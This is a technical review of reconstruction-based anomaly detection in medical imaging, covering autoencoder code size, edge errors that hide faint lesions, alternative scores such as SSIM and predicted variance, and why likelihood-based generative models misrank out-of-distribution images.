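Suppose there are four equally common healthy images, so two bits identify one of them. A lesion can appear in any of four places, which takes another two bits to record. A four-bit code can therefore record both the healthy image and the lesion's position. A two-bit code has only four states, and the healthy images use all of them. Any diseased image must then share a state with a healthy one, and the decoder will output the healthy one.

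Matching the entropy with a two-bit limit controls how much information the code holds, but not which information, so the decoder may still draw the wrong healthy image. Training never includes diseased images, so the encoder might give patient A's diseased scan the state that belongs to patient B. The error would be large enough to flag the scan, but the residual map would show the differences between the two patients as well as the lesion.

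The first step also assumes that the healthy image can be recovered from the diseased one. A large tumour destroys or displaces tissue, so the scan may no longer show exactly what was there before. If so, no code can meet the fourth condition exactly, and the best possible result is a plausible guess at the healthy tissue.

The number of values in a code is also not the same as its entropy. Four 32-bit values can hold up to 128 bits, while 12 bits are enough to give each of 3,851 training images its own label. Networks don't usually exploit all of this capacity, because small changes in the code tend to produce small changes in the output. Reducing the number of values is therefore a practical but imprecise way to limit information.

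### Results for eight code sizes

Cai and colleagues tested the idea by training the same autoencoder with eight code sizes on four datasets. Two contain chest X-rays. In RSNA the abnormal images show lung opacity, and VinDr-CXR has 14 categories of abnormality. The other two, Brain Tumor, with two types of tumour, and BraTS2021, contain brain MRI slices. The table gives the AUROC for detecting abnormal images and, for BraTS2021, the best possible Dice score for locating the tumour.

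| Values in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 | BraTS2021, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 | 0.327 |
| 64 | 0.607 | 0.490 | 0.868 | 0.813 | 0.288 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.327 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.392 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 | 0.380 |
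| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 | 0.408 |

On RSNA, the AUROC rose from 0.605 with 128 values in the bottleneck to 0.729 with 4, then fell to 0.665 with 1. VinDr-CXR followed a similar pattern, but its best AUROC was only 0.613. On Brain Tumor, 32 values worked best, while 4 gave only 0.708 and 1 did much worse than guessing.

Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of normal brain images. MRI shows more tissue detail than an X-ray, and the slices come from different heights in the head, so the code has to be larger. This is plausible, but they did not measure the entropy of either kind of image. They inferred that MRI needs a larger code from the same results that the theory is meant to explain.

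The best bottleneck size for detecting a tumour may also differ from the best size for locating it. On BraTS2021, the AUROC peaked at 16 values and the Dice score at 8. But the Dice scores varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.059 at 8 values, so the ranking of sizes by Dice score is uncertain.

The plain autoencoder at its best size also matched or beat three more elaborate models on AUROC: a VAE, a model with a memory of normal patterns, and a model trained to fill in missing regions. On RSNA, it reached 0.729, compared with 0.696 for the strongest of the three. On VinDr-CXR, the figures were 0.613 and 0.569.

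The comparison was uneven because the other three models all kept a code of 16 values. At that size, the plain autoencoder scored 0.675 on RSNA, slightly below the VAE's 0.679. The results show that changing the code size can matter more than these modifications, but not that a plain autoencoder would still score highest if every model had its best size. The VAE was also better at locating tumours on BraTS2021, with a Dice score of 0.471 against 0.392.

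### When the code is too small

A code that is too small loses information about normal images as well as lesions. Yamaç and colleagues call one form of this failure "meet preference". The "meet" consists of the directions that all groups of normal images share. In the four-pixel example, normal images are either (a, b, 0, 0) or (a, 0, c, 0), so the two groups share only the first pixel.

Suppose the two groups are equally common and a, b and c, measured as differences from the average image, vary around zero by the same amount. The first pixel varies in every image, while the second and third each vary in only half of them, so each has half the first pixel's variance over the whole training set. A linear autoencoder with a one-value code keeps the direction with the largest variance, which is the first pixel. It reconstructs the normal image (1, 1, 0, 0) as (1, 0, 0, 0), with an error of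 1/4, or 0.25. The anomaly (0, 0, 0, 1) also has an error of 0.25, so reconstruction error does not distinguish the two.

Meet preference is the opposite of join blindness: the model rejects normal images because it has kept only what they have in common.

Yamaç and colleagues prove a general version for linear autoencoders. With M equally common groups, the model keeps shared directions before group-specific ones if the shared directions have more than 1/M of the group-specific variance. With ten groups, a shared feature needs only slightly more than a tenth of the variance of a group-specific one. The same weighting applies when groups are unequal. If a healthy variant occurs in 5% of the training images, only 5% of its variance counts, so a small code is likely to drop it. A hospital could then see repeated false alarms for healthy patients with unusual anatomy.

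The proof assumes the groups' own directions are perpendicular to one another, which may not be true of real anatomy. It also doesn't predict an AUROC, because that depends on the anomalies' errors too.

The experimental evidence is limited. On toy data with two normal groups, a linear model with a one-value code had an average error of 1.386 on new normal points and 1.435 on anomalies, and its AUROC was 0.422. The two groups shared no direction, so this test shows that a small code can hurt detection but not that the model favors shared features. On MNIST, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, increasing the code from 2 to 9 values raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. This fits the theory, although a larger code could help for other reasons.

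Something similar may explain why the smallest codes score very low on Brain Tumor. A single number might be enough to draw a typical head but not to record both its shape and the height of the slice. The error would then depend more on how unusual the slice was than on whether it contained a tumour.

### Choosing a size without known anomalies

Cai and colleagues chose the best code sizes using results on test images, including abnormal ones, which they acknowledge is undesirable. A user who has no known anomalies cannot calculate an AUROC, so they cannot choose a size this way.

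Reconstruction error on normal images is a poor guide to code size. It falls as the code grows, so a user who minimised it would choose a large code, and the largest codes in the table gave the worst results on both chest X-ray sets. Using the size that worked best on another dataset is also risky. Using the best size for RSNA on Brain Tumor lowers the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.708, and using the best size for Brain Tumor on RSNA lowers it from 0.729 to 0.628.

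A user with a few known anomalies could tune the bottleneck's size on them, but that size might be wrong for other anomalies. Suppose images have three pixels, which vary independently around their averages by up to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.02. A linear model with a one-value code keeps the first pixel, and one with a two-value code keeps the first two.

If an anomaly shifts the second pixel by 0.5, the one-value model scores it at 0.083 or more, while no normal image scores above about 0.013. The two-value model reconstructs the shift perfectly and misses the anomaly. If an anomaly instead shifts the third pixel by 0.1 and leaves the second at its average, both models score it at 0.003. Many normal images score higher than that with the one-value model, but none score above about 0.0001 with the two-value model, so the anomaly stands out there. The best bottleneck size depends on which anomaly occurs,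 and a user who tuned the size on one of these would miss the other.

Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the entropy of the normal images and adjusting the code to match. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-UVAD*, take a related approach to video. They keep the code at 32 values and add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = reconstruction error + λ · E.

Here E is the code's entropy, estimated from the distances between the codes of different frames. It falls when the codes move closer together. The parameter σ sets how close two codes must be to count as neighbours, and λ sets how strongly the penalty affects training.

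Geng and colleagues trained on unlabelled videos that already contained anomalies. Because normal frames usually outnumbered abnormal ones, the penalty was meant to pull the codes of abnormal frames towards those of normal frames, so that the decoder would reconstruct them as normal. The anomalies were raindrops obscuring the view of a small self-driving car, a protest in a corridor and a fire alarm in a computer-generated scene. The autoencoder's AUROC was 1.000 on all three videos with the penalty, and 0.691, 0.787 and 0.066 without it.

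These are large improvements, but the models were tested on the same frames they had trained on. The method also replaces the choice of code size with the choice of σ and λ. Very small or very large values of σ removed the gap between normal and abnormal frames, and so did extreme values of λ. Geng and colleagues found the ranges that worked by calculating the AUROC from labelled frames, which again requires known anomalies.

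## Errors on normal tissue and the lesions they hide

Flagging anomalies by reconstruction error also assumes that the model reconstructs healthy tissue closely. No practical autoencoder reconstructs it exactly, and the errors are larger in some places than in others. A faint lesion can therefore have a smaller error than a healthy structure elsewhere in the same scan.

### Why errors collect at edges

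Suppose a row of pixels crosses a boundary between dark tissue with intensity 0.3 and bright tissue with intensity 0.7. In half of the training scans the boundary lies one pixel further along than in the other half, and the code is too small to record which. The pixel between the two positions is then 0.3 in half of the scans and 0.7 in the rest. The output with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 0.5, so the model is off by 0.2 at that pixel in every scan and makes no error on either side of it.

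If the boundary can lie in many positions, the averaging spreads over more pixels and the edge looks blurred. Fine detail, such as the folds of the brain's surface, also averages out because it differs from person to person and a small code cannot record it all. A decoder that draws a sharp edge does no better if the edge is one pixel out, because the error at that pixel is then the full 0.4. In *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders*, Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018) identified slightly misplaced edges as a main source of false residuals in industrial inspection.

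### When a healthy edge outscores a lesion

Let h be the brightness that a pixel would have had without the lesion, and let δ be the amount by which the lesion changes it. The scan then shows h + δ. Suppose the model removes the lesion completely but makes its usual small error e at that pixel, so that it outputs h + e. The residual at the lesion is

|(h + δ) − (h + e)| = |δ − e|.

At a healthy pixel elsewhere, with error e′, the residual is simply |e′|. The healthy pixel therefore looks more abnormal than the lesion whenever

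|e′| > |δ − e|.

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, give essentially this condition.

A lesion might be 0.05 brighter than the tissue around it and lie next to an edge with an error of 0.10. If the model replaces the lesion with tissue that matches its surroundings exactly, the lesion's residual is 0.05, half that of the edge. If the model makes that tissue 0.03 too bright, the residual falls to 0.02. If it also reproduces part of the lesion, the residual can be smaller still.

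No threshold can isolate a lesion whose residuals are lower than those of normal edges. Suppose the lesion covers 100 pixels with a residual of 0.05, and 400 edge pixels have a residual of 0.10. A threshold of 0.04 flags all 500, which gives a Dice score of 200/600, or 0.33. A threshold of 0.08 flags only the edges, and the Dice score is 0. With the same model and edges, a lesion 0.30 brighter than its surroundings would get a perfect score at a threshold of 0.2. A model's results on bright lesions are therefore weak evidence of how it will do on faint ones. *IterMask3D* (2025), a more recent brain-scan method, still lists low sensitivity to anomalies that produce subtle errors as a common limitation of reconstruction.

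### A blind spot at average brightness

Meissen and colleagues measured the effect on 800 T2-weighted brain MRI scans of healthy young adults. (T2 is one of several standard MRI settings, which differ in how bright each tissue appears.) They scaled brightness from 0 to 1, and brain pixels averaged 0.446. They trained on 60% of the scans and tested on the central slice of each remaining scan. In each test slice, they placed a disc of uniform brightness at a random position in the brain. The disc had a radius of 20 pixels and covered about 1,250 pixels.

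The first experiment used no trained model. To imitate an autoencoder that removes every anomaly but loses detail, they blurred the original healthy slice and used the result as the reconstruction. They then used average precision to measure how well the residual map ranked disc pixels above healthy ones.

Even slight blurring sharply reduced average precision for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6. Most brain tissue is in this range, so the difference between such a disc and the tissue it replaced is often smaller than the change blurring makes at an edge. Few healthy pixels are brighter than 0.6, so a disc at 0.9 differs from almost anything it could cover by at least 0.3.

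Where the blind spot falls depends on the images. Meissen and colleagues repeated the test after histogram equalisation, a contrast adjustment that makes every brightness level about equally common. The loss of precision then spread symmetrically over the whole brightness range.

Texture hardly affected detection. Randomly shuffling the pixels inside the disc, which destroys all anatomical structure but keeps the brightness values, gave about the same precision as a flat disc at 0.44. Two distortions that pushed the tissue towards or away from the disc's centre were even harder to detect. A radiologist would notice a patch of scrambled tissue at once, but a residual map shows only how much each pixel differs from its reconstruction.

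The team then trained real autoencoders with codes of different sizes, as well as a VQ-VAE, which builds its code from a learned list of entries and reconstructs images very accurately. The VQ-VAE's code has about 328,000 values, five times as many as the image has pixels. The researchers gave the models the healthy slice and compared the output with the altered slice. The results resembled those of the blurring experiment, with the VQ-VAE matching a mild blur and the plain autoencoders a strong one. Models with larger codes did slightly better.

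That test still assumed that the model would remove the anomaly. When the researchers gave the models the altered slice, as a hospital would have to, the ranking of the plain autoencoders reversed, so those with larger codes did worse than those with smaller ones. The VQ-VAE's detection performance fell the most because it copied much of the disc into its output. Models with lower reconstruction error tended to be worse at detecting anomalies.

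*Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* called for more faithful reconstructions, partly to help find small multiple sclerosis lesions. Greater fidelity reduces the errors on healthy edges, but if it comes from a larger code, the model may reproduce the lesion too.

The discs were large, uniform and artificial, so the range from 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't carry over directly to real disease. The condition behind that range still applies, because it depends only on the sizes of the errors.

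### Thresholding brightness without a model

If residual maps mostly find unusually bright regions, the brightness of the original image might work just as well. Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) had already tested this on FLAIR scans in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*. FLAIR is an MRI setting in which fluid appears dark and many tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions appear bright.

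The thresholding method has no learned part. It removes the skull from the image, applies histogram equalisation to the brain, marks every voxel above a threshold and discards connected groups of fewer than 20 voxels. On MSLUB, a set of scans from 30 people with multiple sclerosis, it reached a Dice score of 0.374. The best learned model in the comparison reached 0.333, and a plain autoencoder reached 0.271. On a second multiple sclerosis dataset, thresholding scored 0.431, against 0.342 for the best learned model.

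They also compared thresholding with an ensemble of transformers, a much larger kind of model, on a few central slices. Thresholding scored much higher on MSLUB (0.613 against 0.465) and slightly lower on brain tumours (0.738 against 0.759).

These comparisons are imperfect because Meissen and colleagues copied the competing models' scores from earlier papers instead of retraining them, and some of the preprocessing differed. The Dice scores for thresholding also use the best threshold for each test set. Even so, thresholding uses no knowledge of anatomy and should not have come close to the models' scores.

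The researchers suggested that the learned models were finding lesions by their brightness rather than by comparison with healthy anatomy. Several of the best models produced reconstructions with almost no texture. If the reconstruction of an image x is close to a uniform grey of brightness c, the residual is roughly |x − c|, the absolute difference between the original image and a constant. A bright lesion then stands out in the residual because it was already bright in the image. In the 2022 paper, Meissen and colleagues called such models "white object" detectors.

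Thresholding cannot find dark lesions or lost tissue. Histogram equalisation also replaces each voxel's brightness with roughly its rank within the scan, so a threshold of 0.95 marks the brightest 5% of every brain, healthy or not, before small groups of voxels are removed. The method can show where a known lesion is, but it is poor at detecting whether a scan contains one.

Some researchers have since responded by changing the test images. In *Unsupervised Pathology Detection*, Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues (2023) left FLAIR scans out of their comparison of 13 methods because most anomalies on them are bright. They used chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and other types of brain MRI.

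Cai and colleagues tested raw brightness as a baseline. It located tumours on FLAIR scans with a Dice score of 0.587, compared with 0.392 for their plain autoencoder. Of the reconstruction methods they tested, only a denoising autoencoder did better, at 0.711. On the RSNA chest X-rays, however, brightness identified abnormal images slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.458.

The newest comparison is more favourable to learned models. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, tested four recent methods on T2 scans of 312 tumour patients. Three of them score the difference between the scan and a corrected version of it. When false positives averaged 20 cm³ per scan, those three had Dice scores 0.44 to 0.46 higher than thresholding of the same T2 scans. Fluid is also bright on T2 scans, so thresholding is probably a weaker baseline there. But the three methods, which never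 used FLAIR scans, also had higher Dice scores than thresholding of FLAIR scans.

The finding from 2021 therefore no longer holds for the best current methods on brain tumours. None of the four is a plain autoencoder, though, and faint or small lesions remain a problem. The three reconstruction-based methods found at least 91% of large lesions but at most 12 of 165 small ones. Of the 472 lesions large enough to count, each of the three missed 123 to 137 that scored above the median for that patient's healthy tissue. The residual map showed some sign of these lesions, but the threshold needed to limit false positives was too high to detect them.

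### Dividing by the expected error

If errors at edges are predictable, the score can allow for them. In 2020 Mao and colleagues proposed AE-U, an autoencoder that outputs a variance v for every pixel as well as a brightness. *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images* (2022), which builds on this network, gives the training loss for each pixel as

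(x − x̂)²/v + log v.

The first term favors a large predicted variance where errors are large, while the second keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. If the average squared error at a pixel is s and the predicted variance is v, the loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to v, −s/v² + 1/v, equals zero, which gives v = s. The network thus learns to predict the average squared error at each pixel, and the anomaly score is the actual squared error divided by that prediction.

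In the earlier example, an edge with a typical error of 0.10 has v = 0.01 and scores 0.01/0.01 = 1. If the lesion lies in smooth tissue with a typical error of 0.02, it has v = 0.0004 and scores 0.0025/0.0004 = 6.25, so it now ranks above the edge. But a lesion that leaves the same residual of 0.05 on top of an edge scores only 0.25, so the correction makes it even harder to detect.

Simpler versions estimate the expected variation from healthy people. *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection* (2023) divides the residual at each voxel by the standard deviation of the healthy training scans at that voxel. On brain scans with simulated loss of activity, the correlation between the resulting map and the true affected area rose slightly, from 0.441 to 0.487. *ARES* (2022) corrects the score of a whole image by comparing its error with the errors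 of the training images whose codes are most similar to its own.

Dividing the reconstruction error by the wrong kind of uncertainty could make detection worse. *Bayesian Autoencoder for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds the predicted variance to the disagreement between several reconstructions of the same scan, then divides the squared error by the total. Reconstructions may well disagree most where the scan is unfamiliar, which would lower the scores of the areas the user wants to find. The final score for an image also includes the undivided error, which limits this effect.

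Cai and colleagues compared AE-U with autoencoders that use two other measures, structural similarity and perceptual distance. The table gives the AUROC for detecting abnormal images and, for BraTS2021, the best possible Dice score. LAG contains retinal photographs, some showing glaucoma, and ISIC2018 contains images of skin lesions.

| Score | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | LAG | ISIC2018 | BraTS2021, Dice |
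|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.790 | 0.745 | 0.392 |
| Squared error divided by predicted variance | 0.865 | 0.769 | 0.944 | 0.808 | 0.701 | 0.359 |
| Structural similarity | 0.809 | 0.545 | 0.927 | 0.676 | 0.770 | 0.357 |
| Perceptual distance | 0.875 | 0.753 | 0.957 | 0.856 | 0.684 | 0.452 |

Dividing by the predicted variance raised the AUROC by about 0.2 on both sets of chest X-rays, more than choosing the best code size did. It didn't help locate tumours, perhaps because the network also predicts a high variance inside them. Cai and colleagues changed both the training loss and the score in each case, so the table doesn't show how much the score alone contributed.

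### Comparing patches instead of pixels

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches of two images. For patches p and q, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₚᵩ, it is

SSIM = [(2μₚμᵩ + c₁)(2σₚᵩ + c₂)] / [(μₚ² + μᵩ² + c₁)(σₚ² + σᵩ² + c₂)].

The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare average brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and pattern. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by very small numbers. Identical patches have an SSIM of 1, and the anomaly score is usually 1 − SSIM.

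Bergmann and colleagues compared squared error with SSIM on three pairs of patches, one differing in brightness, one in contrast and one in pattern. All three pairs had the same squared error of 0.25 per pixel, but their SSIM values differed. They also trained an autoencoder on checkerboards and gave it one with grey strokes and dots, which the network removed. The squared-error map gave too much weight to slight inaccuracies along the edges of the squares, while the SSIM map emphasised the marks.

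SSIM is much less sensitive to flat changes in brightness than to changes in pattern. Suppose the reconstruction is a uniform 0.50 and the scan is a uniform 0.55. With the constants that Bergmann and colleagues used, 0.01 and 0.03, the anomaly score is 0.004. If the scan instead alternates between 0.45 and 0.55, every pixel is still off by 0.05, but the score is 0.077, about 17 times as high. This helps detect scratches in fabric, but it can also give a smooth, bright lesion a lower score than healthy texture that the autoencoder has blurred away.

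Results on brain scans fit this explanation. In *Diffusion Models with Ensembled Structure-Based Anomaly Scoring for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) replaced the absolute error with SSIM at the scoring stage. The change raised the Dice score on all four datasets for diffusion models, which rebuild images by removing noise and give sharper results (from 0.443 to 0.574 on tumours). It lowered the score on three of the four for a plain autoencoder (from 0.315 to 0.259 on tumours), which Behrendt and colleagues attribute to blurry reconstructions.

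The best patch size also differed between diseases, so the researchers averaged over several sizes, giving more weight to those that showed larger differences. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) likewise combines several scales to find defects along product seals. *Rethinking Medical Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2024) adds the absolute error to the SSIM score, which should restore some sensitivity to flat changes in brightness.

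A perceptual distance uses a network trained on ordinary photographs to extract features from the scan and its reconstruction, then compares them. Each feature depends on a neighbourhood of pixels, so a slightly misplaced edge may not change it much. In Cai and colleagues' comparison of four scores, the perceptual distance had the highest AUROC on three of the five datasets and the best Dice score, 0.452. But its AUROC fell on skin images, and its Dice score was still below the 0.587 for raw brightness.

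### Cleaning up the residual map

Most brain-imaging studies also process the map after computing it. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes a typical sequence:

1. A median filter replaces each voxel with the median of the 5 × 5 × 5 block around it, which removes isolated errors.
2. The outer layers of the brain are cut away, because the sharp edge there leaves large residuals.
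3. After thresholding, groups of fewer than 7 voxels are discarded.

Each step can also remove lesions. The second step deletes any lesion at the brain's surface. Less obviously, the median filter can delete small lesions. Each block contains 125 voxels, so its median exceeds the threshold only if at least 63 of them do. A lesion of fewer than 63 voxels surrounded by low residuals disappears, however bright it is. Behrendt and colleagues applied this filter to scans with 2 mm voxels, where 63 voxels occupy about 0.5 cm³. The average lesion in MSLUB is smaller, covering 106 voxels of about 1 mm, or roughly 0.1 cm³.

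Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee found that a related clean-up raised one diffusion model's Dice score by 0.085 at the same volume of false positives. Only 0.006 of this came from the clean-up itself, while 0.078 came from lowering the threshold, which the removal of false positives had made possible. The share of lesions found fell from 67.4% to 62.9%. The Dice score can rise even when more lesions are missed, because large lesions contribute most of the overlap.

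Some clean-up steps also rely on an assumption about where disease will be. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Diseases in the Female Pelvis* (2026) multiplies the residual map by a weight that is 1 at the centre of the image, where the uterus lies, and falls to 0.14 60 pixels away. This weighting suppresses errors on surrounding tissue, but also any anomaly there.

*Patch vs. Global Image-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in MR Brain Scans* compares patients with healthy controls instead. It sets the threshold at an extreme quantile of the controls' errors, such as the 98th percentile, and counts the voxels above it in each brain region. Errors at healthy edges still exceed the threshold in both patients and controls, so only an unusually high count suggests disease. This suits early Parkinson's disease, which the paper studies, because a regional difference is useful even without a precise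 outline, but a single small lesion would barely change the count.

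## Why reconstruction error does not measure probability

Squared reconstruction error corresponds to only one part of the calculation of an image's probability. People commonly defend using it to detect anomalies by arguing that anomalies are improbable images and that a high error indicates low probability. But even models that carry out the whole calculation miss similar kinds of anomalies.

### From squared error to a Gaussian likelihood

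Suppose every image comes from a decoder output x̂ = g(z) plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel. The density of an image x given its code z (its probability per unit of volume in the space of images) then satisfies

−log p(x | z) = (1/2σ²) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + (n/2) · log(2πσ²).

The last term is the same for every image, and the sum is n times the mean squared error. Ranking images by reconstruction error therefore ranks them by how improbable each image is given its code.

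The user wants to know how probable the image is overall, which also depends on how common its code is:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz.

A plain autoencoder has no prior p(z) over its codes, so its reconstruction error includes no penalty for an unusual code. In the two-pixel example, suppose scene brightness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the pixel noise σ is 0.02. The overexposed image (1, 1) has a lower error than the slightly noisy image (0.48, 0.52), but the noisy image has a probability density about 77,000 times higher because a brightness of 1 is five standard deviations from the average.

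One could instead define a density from the error as exp(−error(x))/Ω, where Ω is the integral of exp(−error) over all possible images. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* shows that training would then have to minimise the error on normal images plus log Ω. Ordinary training leaves out log Ω, which rises as the network learns to reconstruct more of the image space and would therefore penalise copying. A network that returned every image unchanged would have zero error everywhere, so this definition would make all images equally probable. Normalised autoencoders include log Ω in training.

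### The VAE objective, term by term

A VAE does have a p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each value in the code. The integral over all codes is too expensive to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on the log density:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder outputs for x, and E_q is the average over that distribution. With Gaussian noise, the first term is again the squared error, negated and divided by 2σ², plus a constant.

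The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. If the encoder outputs a mean mₖ and a variance sₖ² for the k-th code value, the divergence is

½ Σₖ (mₖ² + sₖ² − 1 − log sₖ²).

The KL term in a VAE's loss grows as the code moves away from zero and as the encoder specifies the code more precisely. In the two-pixel example, the code of (1, 1) lies about five standard deviations from zero, so its KL penalty is roughly 12 higher than that of an image of average brightness. A user who trains a VAE but scores images by reconstruction error alone ignores the only term that would have flagged the overexposed frame.

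Even the full objective is only a bound on the log-probability the model assigns to an image. The gap between the two is the divergence between q(z | x) and the correct distribution of codes for that image. Training narrows this gap on normal images, but it may be large on unfamiliar ones. The objective also depends on the chosen noise level, σ. Halving σ quadruples the weight of the squared error and leaves the KL term unchanged, so two VAEs can rank the same images differently just because their designers chose different values.

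### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

If the trouble were only that reconstruction error leaves terms out, a model with a complete density should do better. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this. Their main model, Glow, is a normalising flow, an invertible network f that turns an image into a code of the same size. Nothing is lost on the way, so the density is exact:

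log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher likelihood. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

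| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| MNIST digits | MNIST digits | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave a typical SVHN house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a typical animal or vehicle. Images of a single colour received an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per value. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the previous ones, also gave SVHN images higher densities, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than SVHN images.

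Reconstruction error behaves in much the same way. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues also gave house numbers and grey squares more normal scores than photographs. Adding the missing terms corrects the score of the overexposed frame in the two-pixel example, but evidently does not stop house numbers and grey squares from scoring as more normal than photographs.

### What the favoured images have in common

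Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of pixel values. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average images, but SVHN varies less around its average. If a model fits a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to its training data, the log density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the training data average −0.5, while data with the same mean and half the standard deviation average −0.125. Over 3,072 independent values, that difference of 0.375 adds up to 1,152. Their analysis of flows is a crude approximation around the average image, but it is consistent with a simple test in which fading images towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

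In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until a single colour was left, the likelihood rose. Compressed size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood did. This tendency to assign higher likelihood to simpler images is known as complexity bias, and it may also explain the VAE's AUROC of 0.14 on chest CT.

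*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini et al., 2021) gives an exact reason to expect this. A dataset's average negative log-likelihood under a model, measured in bits, equals the dataset's own entropy plus its divergence from the model, and only the divergence reflects unfamiliarity. House numbers average 2.057 bits under their own model, so their entropy is at most about that, and their divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is at least 0.33 bits. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the average for CIFAR-10 photographs is still more than one bit higher than for house numbers, because the photographs contain more detail.

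The penalty might be small because models learn things that hold for nearly all images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows learn local correlations between pixels that are not specific to the training images. A model trained on photographs can learn that neighbouring pixels usually match, which also helps it predict much of an image of a house number. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which favour local patterns, with fully connected ones, detection improved on the problematic pairs of datasets even though the likelihoods got worse.

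### Would the true distribution do the same?

These findings explain which images receive high likelihoods. Whether the models are wrong to give them is a separate dispute.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that a correct model could behave this way. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 3 in 10 trillion. Almost every sequence the coin produces has around 75 heads, because there are so many such sequences. The "typical set" contains the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average, which excludes all heads. Their test therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low, and it detected the out-of-distribution data in several of the difficult dataset pairs.

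Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the models are at fault. The true CIFAR-10 density should be zero for images of house numbers, since nobody would expect to draw one from that distribution, however many samples they took. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice, because replacing a coin-flip sequence with 75 heads in it with the all-heads sequence would produce a set of the same size and slightly higher probability.

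A model can generate good images and still assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to normal ones. Suppose there are a million equally probable normal images and 100 unfamiliar ones with a true probability of zero. If a model moves just 0.01% of its total probability to the unfamiliar images, split evenly, each of them is slightly more probable under the model than a normal image. The average negative log-likelihood of normal images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156, and the model generates an unfamiliar image about once in 10,000 samples. A developer would be unlikely to notice either effect.

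The success of typicality tests doesn't settle whether the models misestimate likelihoods. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that, given this success, the failures alone don't show that the models are miscalibrated. Zhang and colleagues reply that a test that flags unusually high likelihoods would also work if those likelihoods were wrong. Misestimation seems the more natural explanation for the high likelihoods of house-number images, but it relies on an assumption about the true distribution that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test.

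### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set estimation aside and assume that the user knows the true density exactly. Their objection is that density depends on how one records the data. If an invertible function f converts each image x into another representation, the new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

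Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density, although no information is gained or lost.

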